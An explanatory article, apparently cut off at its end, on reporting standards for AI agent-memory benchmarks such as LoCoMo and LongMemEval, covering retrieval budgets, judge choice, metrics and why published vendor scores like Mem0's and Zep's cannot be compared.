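# Reporting standards for agent-memory evaluations: budgets, evidence conditions and failure regimes

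## What does an agent-memory evaluation measure, and what is a reporting card?

An agent-memory evaluation tests whether an AI agent can use information from a long history. The history is usually a series of past conversations with a user, but it can also be a log of the agent's own actions. The agent is a large language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) that runs in a loop and can call tools before it answers, which may include a search of the stored history. The tester asks questions whose answers are somewhere in that history. The result is usually a single figure, accuracy, which is the share of questions the agent answered correctly. A reporting card is a short, fixed list of facts that researchers publish with such a figure so that readers can tell what kind of test produced it.

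Agents need memory because a language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It works from its context, which is the text supplied to it at that moment. Each model has a maximum context length, called its window. Length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an assistant to recall in July what a user mentioned in February, either the whole February conversation has to go back into the context, or something has to find the relevant part.

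### One question, from storage to mark

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits the work of a memory system into three stages: indexing (turning conversations into stored items), retrieval (finding items relevant to a question) and reading (producing an answer from the retrieved items). A test adds a fourth stage, marking the answer. An invented example shows what can go wrong in these stages.

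Suppose a user has a terrier called Biscuit. In February, while asking an assistant for help with a household budget, the user mentions that Biscuit eats 200 grams of dry food a day. In May, in a conversation about booking a kennel, the user says the vet has cut this to 150 grams. Dozens of other conversations surround these two, including one about baking shortbread. In July the tester, acting as the user, asks how much food Biscuit should get each day. The reference answer is 150 grams. The February and May conversations are the evidence sessions, which the benchmark marks as needed for the question. The others are irrelevant sessions, including the one about baking, even though it repeatedly uses the word "biscuit".

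In the first step, storage, the harness (the software that surrounds the model and runs the test) hands over the conversations one at a time. The system has to choose what to keep before it sees any questions. Some systems keep the full text. Others have a language model reduce each conversation to a few facts, and if the note for May reads "user needs a kennel in June", no later step can recover the 150 grams. Wu and colleagues saw this happen in two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze. In August 2024 their annotators typed short histories of three to six conversations into the assistants and then asked them 97 questions. Most of Coze's errors came from facts it had never recorded. ChatGPT generally recorded the fact straight away, but often altered it later while compressing its notes.

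The agent then sends a search query through its memory interface, the set of calls it uses to read or write stored history, and the system returns the best matches. The query "Biscuit food" may return the shortbread recipe. It may also return the February record without the May one, which is worse because the result looks correct. The agent can reword its query and search again several times, but an accuracy figure doesn't show how many searches it needed.

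The search results now enter the model's context, normally up to a fixed cap. If the cap is ten items and the kennel conversation ranks eleventh, the model never receives it. Raising the cap can also hurt performance. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the small model Llama 3.1 8B did sharply worse once the retrieved text passed about 3,000 tokens, while the larger GPT-4o was still improving beyond 20,000.

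Even with both conversations in its context, the model can still answer "200 grams". Wu and colleagues found that, with their best memory design, the system retrieved the right material but gave the wrong answer on 15% to 19% of all questions, which made up 40% to 50% of all errors. Roughly a tenth of the correct answers came without complete retrieval, mostly on questions about facts that had changed, where the system had found the new fact but missed the old one. Finding only the new fact would be enough to answer the question about Biscuit, but a strict measure of retrieval would count it as a failure.

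The last step is marking the answer. Exact string matching would reject "150 g" when the reference answer is "150 grams", so most tests use an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and returns right or wrong. Its verdict can depend heavily on its instructions. Wu and colleagues told their judge to accept an answer that mentions outdated information as long as it also includes the updated answer, so "it used to be 200, now it's 150" passes. That answer might fail under a stricter instruction, and a lax judge could accept "somewhere between 150 and 200". Their judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time in a check on 30 questions of each type. This is good evidence that GPT-4o is reliable with those instructions, but not that LLM judges are reliable in general.

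Whichever of these steps went wrong, the Biscuit question adds the same zero to the accuracy figure.

### Reading everything, or searching

Another way to run the test is to put the whole history into the model's context and ask the question. This long-context test removes the storage and search steps, along with their failures, but the model still has to pick the right sentence out of a lot of text. In a memory-augmented test, the model works only from what the memory system kept and found.

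The same questions can test both. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) compares its own systems with a model that receives the entire dialogue (a full-context baseline), a plain search over 4,096-token chunks, and three existing memory systems (LangMem, Zep and Mem0).

Two results from Wu and colleagues illustrate what each kind of test measures. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly when it received only the evidence sessions, and 60.6% when the same sessions were part of a history of about 115,000 tokens. This loss came from reading alone, since the longer history still contained all the evidence. On the 97 questions with short histories, GPT-4o got 91.8% right when given the full history, while ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o but relying on its memory feature, got 57.7%. Most of this loss came from the memory, since the histories were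 easy to read. Both results are for 2024 models and products and should not be taken as current figures.

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, argue that the two tests measure entirely different things. They describe memory as a compressed and distilled version of the past, built piece by piece as material arrives, and argue that a dataset that presents everything at once cannot test how well a system builds it.

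### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Two datasets recur throughout this field. The older is LoCoMo, introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024). It contains long chats between two invented people. The researchers gave each of two language-model agents a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events, let the agents talk over many sessions, and had human annotators edit the results for consistency. The questions fall into five groups: those with their answer in one place, those that require combining several places, those about dates, those that need general knowledge, and "adversarial" questions meant to trick the model into a wrong answer.

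Sources disagree on the length of a LoCoMo history. The project page of Maharana and colleagues gives an average of 300 turns and 9,000 tokens, over up to 35 sessions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, a survey of memory systems, give about 20,000 tokens. The figures most likely belong to different releases. Wu and colleagues describe LoCoMo as 50 histories, whereas *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) uses 10. The question count varies too. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reports 1,986 questions in total, but its main evaluation drops the adversarial group and uses the remaining 1,540. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) counted 99 errors in the answer key for those 1,540 questions.

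LongMemEval, the dataset of Wu and colleagues, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. It has 500 questions, which test five abilities:

- recalling a specific detail
- combining details from several sessions
- keeping up with facts that change
- reasoning about time
- declining to answer when the user never gave the information

The Biscuit question would belong to the third group. A language model proposed candidate questions, and human experts filtered and rewrote them, keeping about 5%. For each remaining question, the researchers simulated evidence sessions in which the user reveals the fact indirectly, for instance by asking about car insurance instead of saying they bought a car. Human annotators then edited roughly 70% of these sessions. Some questions need evidence from as many as six sessions.

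The rest of each history is padding, which makes LongMemEval useful for studying scale. Half of the padding is simulated chat on other topics, and half comes from two public chat collections, ShareGPT and UltraChat. LongMemEval avoids sessions that would contradict the evidence, so a history can be lengthened without changing the right answer. The two standard sizes are LongMemEval-S, with about 115,000 tokens per question across around 50 sessions, and LongMemEval-M, with about 1.5 million tokens across 500 sessions.

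The two datasets also differ in how much work they require. *LycheeMemory V2* notes that LoCoMo has many questions for each conversation, while LongMemEval-S has one question per history. A system can therefore build its memory of a LoCoMo conversation once and use it to answer a couple of hundred questions, but on LongMemEval-S it has to build a new memory for each question. To reduce this repeated work, Hu and colleagues repackaged part of LongMemEval as five long dialogues with 300 questions between them.

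Length also matters because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a LoCoMo history fits easily into the context window of a modern model, which may hold 128,000 to a million tokens. The dataset may therefore test context length rather than memory. Of the datasets they discuss, they name only LongMemEval-M as large enough to require external memory. A short dataset still shows how well an agent searches if the harness withholds the full history and makes the agent search it. But it cannot show that the search was worthwhile, because the model could have read the full history instead.

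Newer benchmarks test more than recalling facts from chat. MemoryAgentBench, from Hu and colleagues, feeds in text chunk by chunk and tests four abilities: accurate retrieval, learning a new task from examples in the history, understanding a long text as a whole, and selective forgetting. To test selective forgetting, the history includes pairs of contradictory facts, and the agent has to use the later one. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of agents working on tasks such as web navigation, software engineering, database queries and games. These logs are full of code and tables, unlike the casual conversations in LoCoMo. The benchmark has 2,496 questions on real logs, plus a synthetic part in which the logs can be any length.

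### Reporting cards

The idea of documenting machine learning work on a standard sheet predates agent memory. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed a sheet for datasets modelled on those in the electronics industry, which state a component's operating characteristics and recommended uses. Whoever releases a dataset answers a list of questions about why they made it, what is in it, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a similar document for trained models. A model card states what a model is for, how well it performs under various conditions and where its developers advise against using it. Developers now routinely publish model cards or longer documents of the same kind.

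A memory score needs its own reporting card because datasheets and model cards don't fully cover it. A datasheet for LoCoMo would describe the conversations, and a model card for GPT-4o would describe the model, but the number of searches an agent could make and the amount of irrelevant history it had to search through are specific to a particular test.

Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, supply something close to one. Their concern is with claims that a memory system keeps working as history accumulates. They object that accuracy at one fixed history size does not show how far such a claim extends, or whether a later failure comes from the search, from too many calls, from the answer or from the marking. An appendix to their paper, published in May 2026, has a table of eight fields headed "Information to report when evaluating memory scalability".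 They do not call it a card, and they cite neither of the earlier proposals, so the kinship is one of form. In plain words, the fields are:

- Agent and interface: which language model does the searching, and through which memory system.
- Scale range: the smallest and largest histories in the test.
- Evidence condition: what relevant, irrelevant, outdated or conflicting material the agent could reach.
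- Retrieval budget: the largest number of memory calls an agent may make for its answer to count.
- Reliability: the share of runs that end in a correct answer within that budget, or Pass@B.
- Interaction burden: the smallest number of memory calls that at least 90% of runs stay within, or P90R.
- Failure regime: whether runs mainly fail through wrong answers within the budget or through too many calls.
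- Breakdown onset: the first tested history size at which reliability falls below a stated target.

The first four fields describe the test, and the other four describe its outcome, which means little without the first four. If an agent finds Biscuit's 150 grams on its fifth search, the run counts as a success in an ordinary accuracy table. Under a retrieval budget of two calls, the same run is a failure and should be classified as making too many calls rather than as a wrong answer.

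Shao and colleagues wrote the list for claims about growing histories, so it has no field for the judge, the prompts or the amount of text the system consumed. Their paper names its judge (GPT-4o mini) and prints the judge's instructions in full, but someone could fill in all eight fields for another system without naming the judge.

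## Why can two scores on the same memory benchmark not be compared?

In 2025 Mem0 and Zep, two companies that sell memory software for AI agents, published four different LoCoMo scores for Zep's product: 65.99%, 84%, 58.44% and 75.14%. Each company accused the other of running the test wrongly, and each seems to have been at least partly right.

### Mem0 against Zep

Mem0 published first, comparing two versions of its system with Zep and several other rivals on ten LoCoMo conversations (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025). In the basic version, a language model extracts short facts from each exchange, then adds them to the store or uses them to update or delete older facts. The other version also stores relationships between people, places and events as a graph. The researchers ran each test ten times and used an LLM judge to mark the answers. Basic Mem0 averaged 66.88%, the graph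 version 68.44% and Zep 65.99%. The gap between Zep and basic Mem0 is about 14 of the 1,540 questions, far fewer than the 99 errors that penfieldlabs later counted in the answer key.

Zep replied with a blog post, *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, which first claimed 84% and blamed the low score on three mistakes by Mem0's testers. They had given both speakers the role of "user", although the structure they chose expects one user and one assistant, so Zep probably treated them as one user whose identity kept changing. They had put dates in the message text instead of the field Zep reserves for them. They had also run searches one after another, although Zep is built to run them in parallel. The third mistake affects only speed, as Zep's wording makes clear. The first two could well reduce accuracy, especially on questions about dates, but the post gives no score for fixing either one alone.

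Chhikara and colleagues themselves noticed that searches made right after loading the conversations into Zep often failed, while the same searches several hours later did considerably better. They counted this against Zep, which is fair for a product meant for live assistants. But Zep's 65.99% score then depends on how long they waited before searching, which they don't report.

Mem0 disputed how Zep's 84% score on LoCoMo was calculated. *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) quotes Mem0's co-founder from a GitHub issue of 8 May 2025 titled "Revisiting Zep's 84% LoCoMo Claim". The co-founder insisted that a LoCoMo score is the number of correct answers in the first four groups of questions divided by the number of questions in those groups, with the fifth group, the adversarial questions, excluded from both counts. Mem0 recalculated Zep's score as 58.44%.

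The accusation is consistent with the arithmetic if both scores come from the same answers. Of 1,540 questions, 58.44% is 900 correct answers and 84% is about 1,294. The difference of 394 is smaller than the 446 adversarial questions, so adding correct adversarial answers while still dividing by 1,540 could explain all of it. If the adversarial questions were also added to the denominator, even a perfect score on them would raise the total to only 68%.

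Zep then conceded a calculation error and corrected its figure to 75.14%. Atlan, a data-governance company, gives the order of the figures as 84%, 58.44%, 75.14%. Zep described its corrected score as beating Mem0 by 10%, but that is a relative difference; the gap to Mem0's graph version is 6.7 percentage points. The choice of which questions to count doesn't explain the remaining dispute, because 75.14% and 58.44% both leave out the adversarial group. The two scores still differ by about 257 correct answers, and it is still unclear why.

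### The 2026 figures

Both companies now publish much higher scores. In April 2026 Mem0 introduced an algorithm that only adds facts, never overwrites them, and searches by meaning, keyword and name at once. Mem0's *Memory Evaluation* gives 71.4% for the old algorithm and 91.6% for the new one, and its *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* has since listed the new one at 92.5%. Zep claims 94.7% on its product page, *Agent memory built for production*.

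| Published | By | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, paper | Mem0 | 66.88% (graph: 68.44%) | 65.99% |
| 2025, first reply | Zep | – | 84% |
| May 2025, GitHub issue | Mem0 | – | 58.44% |
| 2025, corrected reply | Zep | – | 75.14% |
| 2026, documentation | Mem0 | 91.6% (old algorithm: 71.4%) | – |
| 2026, product page | Zep | 91.6% | 94.7% |

Mem0's rise from 71.4% to 91.6% is the best evidence here that a product improved, because the company presents the figures as scores for its old and new algorithms on the same test. This gain does not account for the whole rise in Mem0's scores since 2025, because even the old algorithm now scores three to five points more than either version did in the paper. Zep gives no score for an older version under its new conditions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its gain came from a better product and how much from an easier test.

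Zep says that it used the same reader prompts and the same judge for both systems. But its figures for Mem0, 91.6% accuracy and 6,956 tokens per question, exactly match those in Mem0's documentation. Zep probably copied them, in which case the comparison depends on how closely Zep reproduced Mem0's set-up. Mem0 is no more careful when it marks Zep's 94.7% as "claimed" and contrasts it with a "third-party" result of 75.1% from ByteRover, another vendor. The 75.1% is Zep's own corrected 2025 figure, rounded, and ByteRover's 66.9% for Mem0 matches the 2025 paper, so ByteRover appears to have reused old scores rather than run an independent test.

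A table from Memori Labs, also a vendor, lists Zep at 79.09%, LangMem at 78.05% and Mem0 at 62.47%. This puts LangMem almost 16 points ahead of Mem0, whereas Mem0's paper put it almost nine points behind, so the order is still unsettled.

### The full history and the plain files

In Chhikara and colleagues' 2025 Mem0 paper, the full-context baseline scored 72.90%, higher than any of the memory systems, using about 26,000 tokens per conversation. Zep, like Jiang and colleagues, concludes that LoCoMo is too short to test memory. That seems right for accuracy, since Mem0's extraction of facts hurt accuracy more than it helped at this length. Memory can still be useful here, because basic Mem0 passed 1,764 tokens to the model on average and answered 95% of questions within 1.44 seconds, compared with 17.12 seconds for the full history. The result also doesn't show which approach would do better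 on histories ten times as long. Chhikara and colleagues claim that their systems perform consistently "regardless of conversation length", but they did not test this, because their ten conversations were all about the same length.

Letta, the company behind the agent memory system MemGPT, published a second result unfavourable to specialised memory. For *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), its researchers put each LoCoMo conversation into a file and gave an agent running on GPT-4o mini three tools: search by meaning, exact text search, and a call to submit its answer. The agent had to search by meaning first, but could then reword its query and search any number of times. It scored 74.0%, which Letta compared with the 68.5% that Mem0 had reported for its graph version.

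The result shows that a score in this range does not require a store of extracted facts or a graph. It doesn't show that files beat Mem0, because Letta compared its own run with a published number. The files were also not just plain text, since Letta's software automatically indexes them for search by meaning. The agent's freedom to keep searching may explain the score better than the files do, which is also Letta's view. A reader can't judge that from the 74.0% alone, but could from a card that gave the retrieval budget and the number of calls.

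### Seven differences a score can hide

In *SmartSearch*, Derehag, Calva and Ghiurau (2026) wanted to rank their own search system against published LoCoMo scores, but concluded that most of those scores could not be ranked together. The scores differed in the answering model, the answer prompt, the judge and its instructions, the metric, and the part of the dataset used. Two more differences came up in the Mem0–Zep dispute: how the testers loaded the history and how much retrieved text the model received.

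The full-context baseline, which reads everything, scored 77.1% under one published set-up and 91.2% under another, while SmartSearch scored 91.9% and 93.5%. SmartSearch's lead was therefore almost 15 points in the first set-up and about two in the second. Because the change of set-up raised the two scores by different amounts, no fixed correction can convert scores from the first set-up into scores from the second.

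The eight fields that Shao and colleagues propose would reliably reveal only one of the seven differences, the answering model, so reports need separate lines for the other six.

Two scores on the same benchmark may not cover the same questions. *CoMem* (2026) reports two scores for one system from the same run: 48.64% on the 1,540 ordinary questions and 38.27% on all 1,986, which include 446 adversarial questions. Scoring code also fails most often on the adversarial questions. According to Tanguturi, a script distributed with Mem0's code marks any reply wrong when the reference answer is blank, as it is for 444 of the 446. AutoMem, another vendor, found that its own code had been awarding a false 100% on the adversarial questions.

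A card should give the number of questions in each group as well as the total, because the same group name can refer to different questions. Tanguturi counts 282, 321, 96 and 841 questions in the first four groups. An overall score is the average of the group scores, weighted by those sizes. Mem0's 2025 group scores average to its published 66.88% only if "open-domain" means the group of 841 questions, and its 2026 scores average to 91.6% only if it means the group of 96. Mem0's open-domain scores of 72.93% in 2025 and 76.0% in 2026 are therefore for different questions. Derehag and colleagues claim a lead of more than 20 points on "open-ended" questions, but by the same arithmetic they are comparing their score on the 841 questions with their rivals' scores on the 96.

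**Ingestion** covers the roles and dates that Zep complained about, and the wait before the first search. In a four-system comparison reported in *ZenBrain* (2026), the testers ran each system three times but did not empty Mem0's store between runs, so its search results changed from run to run. The systems also used different embedding models (the models that turn text into numbers for search by meaning), and the paper cannot establish which model one of them used. With a line such as "both speakers stored as users, dates in message text, searched immediately, store not emptied", Zep's engineers would have known what was wrong before they reran anything.

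Scores on the same benchmark also depend on the backbone, the model that answers the questions. *TEM* (2026) keeps the memory method and the judge fixed and changes only the answering model. Its system scores 28% to 29% on LoCoMo with Llama 3.1 8B and 36% to 38% with Qwen3.5 9B. The paper also lists published scores for Mem0, Zep and others beside the models that produced them, and warns that these scores do not form a common ranking. Most cards would name the model anyway, but a table that copies the score may omit it.

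Mem0's answer prompt handles part of the memory system's job. It instructs the model to trust the most recent memory when two conflict and to convert phrases such as "last year" into actual dates. The first instruction makes the model more likely to answer "150 grams" when its context includes both of Biscuit's rations. Chhikara and colleagues print the prompts for their own two versions but not for Zep or the full-context baseline, so readers can't tell whether the others had the same instructions. A report should include the answer prompt for every system in its results table.

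Two scores on the same benchmark may come from different judges with different instructions. Chhikara and colleagues print their judge's instructions, which tell it to be "generous" and to accept an answer that "touches on the same topic" as the reference. Read literally, that would allow "200 grams" when the reference is "150 grams". They describe the judge only as a separate and more capable model. Hebb Mind, a competing memory project, says that Mem0 uses GPT-4o mini, which is also the model Mem0 runs on. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) notes that one system's evaluators use a five-point scale and another's have not published their prompt. A name like "gpt-4o" can later point to a newer version, so the card needs the judge's dated version as well as its instructions. How much these choices change a score has to be measured separately.

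Two scores on the same benchmark may use different metrics, and a percentage alone doesn't show which one was used. The original LoCoMo paper scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. Chhikara and colleagues point out that "Alice is born in July" scores well on F1 even when the right answer is March. In their results, the choice of metric can change how systems rank. On the questions they call single-hop, ChatGPT's memory feature scores lower than Zep on F1 (34.30 vs. 35.74) but higher with an LLM judge (63.79 vs. 61.70).

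**Amount of text retrieved.** Zep's *The Retrieval Tradeoff* reports that the company's system gained 10.4 points when it retrieved roughly four times as many tokens, with no change to the product. Mem0's page comparing the two products lists a 16-point gain for the same Zep settings, so the vendors disagree even about the size of this effect. Mem0's own retrieval grew from 1,764 tokens per question in its 2025 paper to 6,956 in 2026, and an earlier version of its documentation said that the newer results allow up to 200 retrieved memories per question. Mem0 publishes the average number of tokens beside its scores, which readers need in order to see that the new algorithm also had about four times as much text to answer from.

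### Finding the evidence is not answering the question

The most misleading mistake with metrics is to confuse answer accuracy with retrieval recall. Recall is the share of the marked evidence that appears in the search results, and it can be measured without the system answering any questions. Recall@10 counts only the first ten results.

Derehag and colleagues' results show that a reader can't infer answer accuracy from retrieval recall alone. Their search finds 98.6% of the evidence on LoCoMo, but it does so by returning 431 of a conversation's 601 passages on average, and the first useful passage is at position 195. Without a ranking model to move the useful passages up, only 22.5% of the evidence remains after the software cuts the results to fit the token budget. The version without a ranking model still answered 76.8% of questions correctly, and the full system answered 91.9%.

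Hebb Mind reports 95.75% Recall@10 and 77.9% correct answers for its own system, and says that only the second figure is comparable with Zep's 75.14%. Other developers are less careful about this distinction. Supermemory cites a Recall@10 of 83.5%, against 69.3% for "major providers", and calls itself "more accurate". MemPalace's developers advertised a LoCoMo score of 100% as more than twice Mem0's. *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked*, published by the competitor Vectorize, objects that MemPalace had received all the context, so its score measured reading and not retrieval. A card could prevent most of this confusion by stating whether the percentage refers to evidence found or questions answered correctly.

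### When outsiders rerun the test

Several people have tried to reproduce published LoCoMo scores and failed. Tanguturi lists three GitHub complaints about Mem0, one from May 2025 and two from January 2026. In one of the January complaints, according to Hebb Mind, a user ran Mem0's evaluation with GPT-4o mini and got about 20%. penfieldlabs makes a similar complaint about EverMemOS, another memory system with a high published score.

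These failures are weaker evidence of false claims than they may appear. A result of 20%, where the paper reports 67%, looks more like a broken set-up than proof that the paper exaggerated. Mem0 also says that its 2026 scores come from its paid platform, which has optimisations missing from the free code, and that users of the free code should expect different numbers. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that anyone who downloads the free code is testing a different system under the same name. The card would need to record whether the score belongs to the paid platform or the free code, and which version the testers ran.

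## What should a report say about budgets?

A report has to state the budget, because an agent that can search its memory thirty times is taking a different test from one that can search it once, even if the questions and the judge are the same. Shao and colleagues set their budget in memory calls, and two of the systems they tested swap places in the ranking when that budget changes.

They built agents on three Qwen3 models, with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters, and paired each with six memory systems: OpenClaw, MemOS-text, Mem0, MemOS-Tree, HippoRAG and LiCoMemory. The two that matter most here, HippoRAG and LiCoMemory, both store the history as a graph of connected people, things and facts. HippoRAG answers a question from a single search, while LiCoMemory lets the agent keep searching.

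Most questions came from LongMemEval, with a smaller set from LoCoMo. The histories ranged from the evidence sessions alone to the evidence plus 400 irrelevant sessions (about a million tokens). Every search returned the same number of items whichever system ran it (12 for the graph systems). GPT-4o mini graded the final answers without seeing the searches that led to them. The main budget was two memory calls.

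### Counting calls

For each run, let R be the number of calls the agent made to its memory, and let C be 1 if the judge accepted the final answer and 0 if it did not. For a budget of B calls:

Pass@B = (number of runs with C = 1 and R ≤ B) ÷ (number of all runs)

P90R = the smallest r for which (number of runs with R ≤ r) ÷ (number of all runs) ≥ 0.9

Suppose an agent tries ten questions about Biscuit the terrier, with these results:

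| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory calls (R) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Correct (C) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Six of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 60%. Only runs 1, 2, 4 and 5 are right within two calls, so Pass@2 is 40%. Run 7 is also right within three calls, which raises Pass@3 to 50%, and run 9 is right within five, which raises Pass@5 to 60%. Eight runs needed at most three calls and nine needed at most five, so P90R is 5.

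Pass@B cannot exceed accuracy, and it cannot fall as B rises. It is unrelated to pass@k in code generation, which gives a model credit if any of k attempts works.

P90R covers wrong answers as well as right ones. Shao and colleagues prefer it to the median because extra searching shows up first on the hard questions. In the example, the median is two calls, even though two of the ten runs needed five or more. But P90R doesn't reflect how many calls the top tenth of runs made. If run 10 had made 60 calls instead of 6, P90R would still be 5. A report on a system that sometimes gets stuck in a loop should also give the maximum.

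### The same runs, a different winner

With Qwen3-8B and 400 irrelevant sessions, Shao and colleagues have 2,000 finished runs for each of the two graph systems.

| System | Accuracy | Pass@2 | Pass@3 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 58.15% | 58.15% | 58.15% | 58.15% |
| LiCoMemory | 63.10% | 52.20% | 53.60% | 63.10% |

LiCoMemory has higher plain accuracy than HippoRAG. HippoRAG leads by six points when an answer has to arrive within two calls, but LiCoMemory leads again at five. HippoRAG's score stays the same because it never makes a second call. All four scores in each row come from the same runs, so the agents' behaviour doesn't differ between columns.

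The gain from each extra call also matters. Of the 218 answers LiCoMemory got right after more than two calls, only 28 came on the third call, and the other 190 needed a fourth or fifth. On these figures, HippoRAG is still the better choice for a product with time for three calls but not five.

Chance doesn't explain the gap at two calls, because the 95% confidence interval is only 2.3 points either side of each score. But the reversal occurs only with the smallest model. At two calls, LiCoMemory beats HippoRAG by 15 points with Qwen3-32B and by 11 with Qwen3-235B. The larger models are better at stopping at the right time, as shown by LiCoMemory's P90R, which falls from 5 to 4 to 2 as the model grows.

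The LoCoMo results come close to a second reversal. With Qwen3-32B and 400 irrelevant sessions, LiCoMemory answers 67.0% of questions correctly but only 57.4% within two calls, compared with HippoRAG's 58.5%. That one-point lead is based on 282 questions, with an interval of six points either way, so it's weak evidence that HippoRAG is better there.

### Stopping the agent, or counting afterwards

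Shao and colleagues let each run finish, without stopping the agent after its second call, and then used the log to determine whether the run had stayed within the budget. One of their own checks shows how much this differs from imposing a limit during the run.

In an earlier batch of LiCoMemory runs, the harness allowed the agents fewer steps, and no run made more than two memory calls. The researchers repeated every run that had made exactly two, this time with a limit of six steps. For Qwen3-8B, this was 4,485 of 10,000 runs, spread over five history sizes. Replacing the old runs with the new ones raised accuracy by 1.71 points, from 61.52% to about 63.2%, but lowered Pass@2 from 61.52% to 52.80%.

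When the agent was allowed more calls, it kept searching, and the share of runs with more than two calls rose from zero to 37.65%. Some questions that it had answered correctly after two calls now took three or more, so they no longer counted towards Pass@2, even though the agent had not become worse at answering within two calls. Pass@2 fell much less for the larger models, by 1.75 points for Qwen3-32B and 0.03 for Qwen3-235B.

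The two Pass@2 figures, for the same model, memory system and questions, are almost nine points apart. The 61.52% figure estimates how well the agent does when it is stopped after two calls, while the 52.80% figure measures how often it finishes within two calls when there is no such limit. A company that plans to enforce a two-call limit needs the higher figure.

This also weakens the reversal, because LiCoMemory might well have beaten HippoRAG under a real two-call limit. The 61.52% covers all five history sizes, so it isn't strictly comparable with HippoRAG's 58.15% at 400 irrelevant sessions. But LiCoMemory's Pass@2 with this model barely depends on history size (53.5% with the evidence alone, 52.2% with 400 irrelevant sessions added). The reversal is a sound finding about how to score finished runs, but a poor reason to choose HippoRAG for a product that cuts the agent off.

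Imposing a limit causes a different problem, because some agents reach it without answering. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) compares four ways of giving an agent memory, with a cap of 30 tool calls. Of 386 runs, 90 produced no answer, and 79 of those stopped at exactly 30 calls. Among the runs that did answer, the median was seven calls. The paper estimates that the cap changed success rates by one to four percentage points. A shared cap can still favour one system, although the paper argues that this one didn't because it was the same for all four. When Shao and colleagues gave HippoRAG and LiCoMemory the same two-call budget, one lost eleven points and the other lost none. A report should therefore state how many runs hit the limit for each system.

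### Does the agent know its budget?

Agents seem to work differently when they know how much of their budget is left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents that search the web in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. Their Budget Tracker adds a short note after every tool result with the number of searches and page visits the agent has used and the number remaining. It also opens with advice on how to behave when the budget is large or small.

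On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% correctly with a budget of 10 calls per tool. Raising the budget to 100 increased accuracy to 12.6%, at a cost of 9.9 cents per question. Keeping the budget at 10 and adding the tracker, which tells the agent about its budget, increased accuracy about as much, to 12.8%, at a cost of 6.8 cents per question.

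The gains are small in absolute terms, and the variation between repeated runs, where Liu and colleagues report it, is often about a point. Some of the gains may also come from the tracker's advice. Still, accuracy rose with the tracker for all three models on all three web-research benchmarks, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Knowing the budget helps an agent only if it can act on that information. In *ContextBudget*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) limited the amount of text in the agent's context instead of the number of calls. Before reading a new search result, the agent learns the result's length and the remaining room, then decides whether to summarise none, some or all of what it already has. They trained a model to make these decisions. Hiding the budget from the trained agent lowered its scores considerably, but showing the budget to an agent that could not summarise hardly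 changed that agent's scores.

Neither experiment tested search in a store of past conversations, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The direction is probably the same, since an agent with two memory searches left has good reason to word them carefully. Shao and colleagues avoided giving their agents a different prompt for each budget, because that would have changed the agents' behaviour as well as the scoring. This was right for their purpose, but their Pass@2 therefore comes from agents that were not trying to finish in two calls.

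A budget entry for the main results could read: "Two memory calls, counted after the run; no budget-specific prompt; two-call runs repeated with a limit of six steps." An entry with only "B = 2" omits details that made a difference of almost nine points for Qwen3-8B.

### How much text comes back

Two agents can make the same number of calls but read very different amounts of text. Shao and colleagues fix the number of items returned per search, but items vary in length. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) points out that in current memory systems an item may be one turn of a conversation or the summary of a whole session. A "top ten results" setting can therefore return a few hundred tokens in one system and tens of thousands in another.

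One proposed measure, Retrieval Scope, is the number of stored tokens the language model reads while searching and answering, divided by the total number it could have searched. It includes text that the model reads during the search and then discards, which a count of the final prompt would miss. But because it is a ratio, a system that compresses the history to a tenth of its length and reads a tenth as many tokens can have the same Retrieval Scope as one that keeps everything. A report should therefore also give the number of tokens read.

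He and colleagues raised most systems' limits until each read at least as large a share as a plain search over the raw conversations. They also ran two versions of the plain search, one of which allowed a second search if the first had not found enough. With GPT-5.6 Luna on LongMemEval-S, a single search scored 82.0%, behind two of the specialised memory systems at 84.0%. Allowing the second search raised the score to 90.0%, above all eleven memory systems. On a sample of 100 questions, the two-point deficit is only two questions, but the eight-point gain is harder to attribute to chance.

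The largest effect of this kind comes from Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, who tested memory for research papers instead of conversations. They loaded 81 papers on AI memory into each system and asked 66 questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote most systems' answers from whatever text they returned, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers out of ten. The researchers first let each system return as much as it liked. They then changed only the search settings, aiming for about 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000 characters per question. (The budget is in characters, and an English token is roughly four of them.)

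| System | Score, no cap | Characters returned | Score, 30,000 target | Characters returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 8.04 | 2,552,000 | 5.27 | 59,000 |
| Plain search | 7.22 | 21,000 | 7.25 | 31,000 |
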